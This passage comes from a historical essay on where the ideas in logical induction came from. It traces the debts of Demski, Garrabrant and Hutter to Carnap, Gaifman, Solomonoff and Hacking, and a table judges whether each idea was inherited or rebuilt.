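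- Scott Aaronson had argued in 2013 that logical uncertainty needs the theory of computational complexity, and this provided "some inspiration" for limiting traders to efficient programs.

Gaifman is not on this list, and Carnap appears only as one of many contributors to Bayesian probability. Garrabrant and colleagues call Hacking's methods ultimately unsatisfactory but their own approach quite similar to his in spirit. They do not say they derived it from his work.

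They also say that coherence and non-dogmatism were not among the requirements they designed the algorithm to meet. If that is an accurate description of how they worked, the older programme gave them a checklist for judging the result rather than material to build it from. (A published paper often presents a tidier order than the one in which people found things, so this is weaker evidence than a dated notebook would be.)

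### Two indirect routes

Carnap influenced agent foundations through Ray Solomonoff, who attended his courses while studying physics at the University of Chicago around 1950. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964), Solomonoff stated his problem in Carnap's notation, as finding c(a, T), the degree of confirmation that the symbols a will come next, given the sequence T so far.

Solomonoff kept Carnap's aim of fixing a prior before any observations and deriving all later predictions from it, but he dropped nearly everything else. He replaced state descriptions with sequences of symbols and gave short programs more weight, whereas Carnap had treated all individuals alike. He also lost the logic, because a sequence of bits has no "not" or "for all". When Demski took up Solomonoff's prior half a century later, he had to put the logic back, and he didn't mention that Carnap had begun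 with sentences.

The other route runs through Hutter, who had worked for years on Solomonoff's theory. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* began as a talk at a 2011 workshop in New York on combining probability and logic. Hutter and his co-authors say that they build on Gaifman, and that the "many beautiful ideas" in Gaifman's paper with Snir deserve wider attention. They follow Scott and Krauss in naming the condition on quantified sentences after Gaifman, and they take the term "non-dogmatic" from Gaifman and Snir.

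*Logical Induction* later uses both names and cites Hutter's paper for each of the two properties. Its survey does not mention Scott and Krauss, although the first of the two names goes back to them. The shared names are the clearest evidence of inheritance in the record, because two groups would not independently name a property after the same person.

The property that carries Gaifman's name in agent foundations looks like Hutter and colleagues' version of it. Garrabrant and colleagues say that Gaifman proposed in 1964 that belief in a universal law should approach certainty as the reasoner sees all its instances. The condition Gaifman proposed equates the law's probability with the limit of the probabilities of ever longer conjunctions of its instances. Carnap's m* can satisfy this condition and still give the law probability 0. To learn the law, a reasoner must also give it a positive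 probability at the start, and Hutter and colleagues combined the two requirements.

Garrabrant and colleagues trace non-dogmatism, the requirement that every consistent sentence get positive probability, to Carnap. This attribution needs a similar correction. Carnap required a positive weight only for state descriptions, and he accepted probability 0 for laws about an infinite population, so his own prior fails the requirement. Hintikka's priors come closer to meeting it.

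### Idea by idea

Researchers in agent foundations also borrowed from each other, and usually said so. For example, the online post *Asymptotic logical uncertainty a modification to the Demski prior* presents a version of the prior, developed with Fallenstein and Demski, that draws programs instead of sentences. The table leaves out such cases. Apart from the prediction markets, it compares the later work only with work from before 2012.

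| Idea | First statement | Later version | Evidence of borrowing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent probabilities for quantified sentences | Łoś, Gaifman (1964) | Demski's rules; Christiano's draft; limits of a logical inductor | Demski follows Weatherson; the draft lacks a rule; the 2016 proof uses Gaifman's theorem | Rebuilt in 2012 and 2013, inherited by 2016 |
| Coherence within a finite stock of sentences | Gaifman (2004) | Hahn's note | Demski's paper, which Hahn discusses, summarizes the proposal | Probably borrowed |
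| Positive probability for whatever is consistent | Carnap, for state descriptions | Non-dogmatism | The name comes from Gaifman and Snir, probably through Hutter | Name inherited, requirement strengthened |
| Learning a law from all its instances | Gaifman's condition | Gaifman inductivity | The name, and citations of Hutter | Inherited at second hand |
| No computable method learns everything | Putnam | Sawin and Demski's theorem | The search for precedents came after the proof | Rebuilt for arithmetic |
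| More weight for simpler hypotheses | Solomonoff | Demski's prior; the algorithm of logical induction | Both papers say so | Inherited, and from Carnap only in its aim |
| No sure loss to a bookie | Ramsey, de Finetti | No efficient trader can exploit the prices | Garrabrant and colleagues name it as an inspiration | Inherited and changed |
| A bookie with limits | Hacking, who limits knowledge | Limits on computing time | They cite Hacking for a similar spirit and Aaronson for inspiration | Partly inherited |
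| Beliefs as prices in a market of learners | Beygelzimer and colleagues | The algorithm of logical induction | They call their results an extension | Inherited from machine learning |
| Listing conditions and testing which fit together | Pure inductive logic | The lists of 2013 to 2016 | None | Parallel work |

Whether the group inherited or rebuilt the idea of coherence depends on the date, which is probably why people who look at different documents reach different conclusions. Demski's seven references show that he started with Solomonoff and took his axioms from a paper on a different kind of logic. By 2016 the group had read the work it had earlier done without, and *Logical Induction* cites Gaifman among its foundations.

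Whether the problem was a different one also depends on whether we compare it with Gaifman's work of 1964 or of 2004. In 1964 he could not have stated the logical induction criterion in his own terms, because his probabilities don't change with time and already give every theorem probability 1, which leaves a trader nothing to learn before a proof arrives. In 2004 he could have come close. A reasoner whose stock of sentences grows has a sequence of probability assignments, each constrained by more deductions than the last, and one can ask how good the early ones are. Gaifman had arrived at the alignment researchers' question eight years before Demski's paper, but not at their answer, which was to judge the whole sequence by what an efficient trader could earn from it.
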